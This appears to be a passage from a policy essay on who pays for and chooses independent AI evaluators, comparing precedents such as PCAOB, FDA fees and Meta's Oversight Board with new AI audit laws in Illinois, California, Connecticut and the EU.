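The best evidence that assigning evaluators works comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced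 their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it's unclear how much the random assignment contributed. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its users.

### Where companies already pay for oversight

Four existing arrangements show how a company's money can support an outside check, and where the protection is weak.

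| Arrangement | Who sets the payment | Who picks the reviewer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | The board, with the SEC's approval | Companies pick their auditors, and the board picks which audits to inspect | Board staff leaked inspection plans to an audit firm |
| Drug-review fees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Congress and the FDA, after talks with industry | The FDA, from its own staff | Deadlines may have rushed some approvals |
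| Health Effects Institute | The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry | Independent committees | No comparable scandal, but its sponsors can stop paying |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | Meta helped pick the first members, and the board and its trustees pick later ones | Meta can still change its own policies without the board |

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to supervise the firms that audit public companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as a model for compulsory fees. But those fees fund the PCAOB, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is therefore a closer precedent for Brundage's plan than for theirs.

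Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through people the firm had hired from the board. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI oversight body would recruit from an even smaller group of specialists and face the same risk. Compulsory fees did not protect the PCAOB from politics either. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed that part.

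Drug-review fees come closest to making companies pay for a review without letting them choose the reviewer. Since 1992, companies have paid the FDA to review their applications, and a full application now costs more than $4 million. A company can't take a rejected drug to a more lenient American agency. But the FDA accepted deadlines in return for the fees. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed the finding. Congress must renew the fee law every five years, and the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry each time, so companies have some influence over how fast the agency works.

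The Health Effects Institute studies how air pollution harms people. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that upheld a Harvard study linking fine particles to early death, a finding that gave regulators grounds for stricter limits. This record is encouraging, but the institute studies pollution in general, whereas an AI evaluator may have to report that one company's new product is dangerous. That company would have a much stronger reason to interfere.

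Meta created the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions about what users may post. It put an initial $130 million into a trust that it can't revoke. The trust holds the members' contracts, and nobody can end one without the trustees' agreement. This protects members from retaliation but doesn't guarantee the board's influence or future income. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily. The board still needs Meta to top up the trust, which Meta did in 2026.

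### What the new laws require

None of the laws passed so far creates a fund that assigns evaluators.

| Law or code | What it requires | From when | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit of each large frontier developer | 1 January 2028 | The developer, which also picks the auditor |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for designating IVOs, with no duty to hire one | The state must set them by 1 January 2028 | The company under assessment may pay |
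| California AB 1405 | Registration of people and firms that conduct certain AI audits | 1 January 2029 | Auditors pay a yearly fee |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | Passed in May 2026 | Presumably the companies that take part |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluations of the riskiest general-purpose models, if the developer has signed | The underlying duties began in August 2025, and enforcement in August 2026 | The developer must give free access, but no common fund pays evaluators |

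Illinois is the only state that makes a developer hire an outside auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days and must describe and justify any redactions.

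The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law and followed its own published safety framework, so the auditor doesn't have to test a model. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. It could also hire a different auditor every year, and no public body inspects the auditors' work. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company the law covers. Developers will share the state's cost of administering the scheme through a fee, which doesn't pay for audits.

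California's SB 813 only sets up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. IVOs must tell the state each year about changes in their funding that affect their independence. The 2028 date in the statute binds the state agency, although Kalkar and colleagues treat it as a deadline for evaluators to obtain the designation.

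Under an earlier version, if a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is an improvement because a certificate that protects a company from lawsuits gives it a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Connecticut kept a form of this legal advantage by letting companies that pass its verification use the result as evidence in civil cases.

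AB 1405's rules also became weaker. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a client during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It also forbids any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, which could cover some of the same cases but leaves much more to interpretation.

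Organisations that stood to gain from the details of these laws helped shape them, though people with auditing experience can also improve a bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. Fathom, which has also given money to AVERI, says in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that philanthropists fund it and that it refuses corporate donations. The head of BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, testified about AB 1405, which the firm supports. In Illinois, lawmakers amended the rules on auditors' qualifications and confidential information after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

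The EU code is voluntary, but following it helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories have to arrange independent evaluations only if they can find qualified evaluators, an exception that may matter a great deal while so few evaluators are qualified. By January 2026 many developers had signed, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

Congress had two proposals before it in autumn 2026, neither of which had become law by October. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license IVOs to audit frontier developers twice a year. It would also override some state laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require assessments every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. Justine Gluck of the Future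 of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Government institutes as testers and funders

A government can also pay for evaluation from taxes and do the work itself. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in January 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had far less; in 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, roughly an eighth of the British figure. The federal bills would therefore make a small office responsible for licensing evaluators or developing the standards they use.

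The British institute also funds outside researchers. It supports METR and runs the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with more than £15 million for research on keeping AI under human control. The project has industry backers too, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is a major shareholder in Anthropic. A researcher who takes one of its grants may therefore depend partly on a developer's money. The institutes have relied on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models, so a developer can refuse access.

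Politicians can change what government AI institutes study. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who wanted public money to test models for bias lost a possible funder, although the findings about bias had not changed. That June the US government removed "Safety" from its own institute's name and gave it a larger role in promoting American industry. Long-term budgets and a legal duty to publish would protect these institutes better, but a new legislature could repeal both.

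### What licensing would do to volunteers

California's registration rule won't stop people from testing a public chatbot in their spare time. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and an auditor as someone who does such audits on behalf of someone else. If AB 1405 follows the same definitions, a Masakhane volunteer who measures how well a model translates Igbo would not have to register, but a volunteer group that offered a hospital a free compliance audit probably would.

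Individuals, universities and nonprofits can all apply to become IVOs in California. They will have to document their competence, methods and handling of conflicts of interest, and the state can suspend them for lapses in cybersecurity. Illinois requires auditors to have previously employed or contracted with experts in frontier safety, which a new group may not have done.

Fixed costs like these burden small organisations most. Suppose registration, insurance, security and staff certificates cost $60,000 a year. A firm that does 40 audits a year spends $1,500 on them per audit, while a group that does two spends $30,000. California has not set its registration fee yet. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes capping the fee at reasonable administrative costs, but the fee may be the smallest part of the expense.

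Licensing also helps small groups in some ways. A good evaluator with no contacts at OpenAI could win work through a recognised qualification. Kalkar and colleagues propose scaling the paperwork to an organisation's size, licensing evaluators for narrow specialities and letting several small organisations bid together. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting people without accreditation do limited technical jobs under a qualified lead auditor, and suggests training graduate students and other academics to earn extra income this way.

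Legal protection for testers may become less equal. The federal discussion draft would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, but an unpaid tester without a licence who found the same fault as an IVO would still depend on the developer's promises not to sue.

Volunteers may also do work for the licensing system itself. California must consider existing standards from auditors and independent experts when it writes its criteria, and must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. ForHumanity's volunteers, who already draft audit rules, could contribute a lot. But the law provides no money for volunteers' time, so they would have to take time off work to attend meetings that companies can pay their engineers to attend.

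Kalkar and colleagues' plan is the only one of the three that sets aside money for newcomers. One of the fund's five accounts would give open, time-limited grants for training, proficiency tests and methods that others can reuse. The proposal gives no size for this account, but in the hypothetical $150 million fund, even 5 percent would provide $7.5 million a year, enough for 75 grants of $100,000. These grants could help a volunteer group write a new test or qualify as an IVO. Shared tools such as EleutherAI's harness would also need money for maintenance after their grants ran out.
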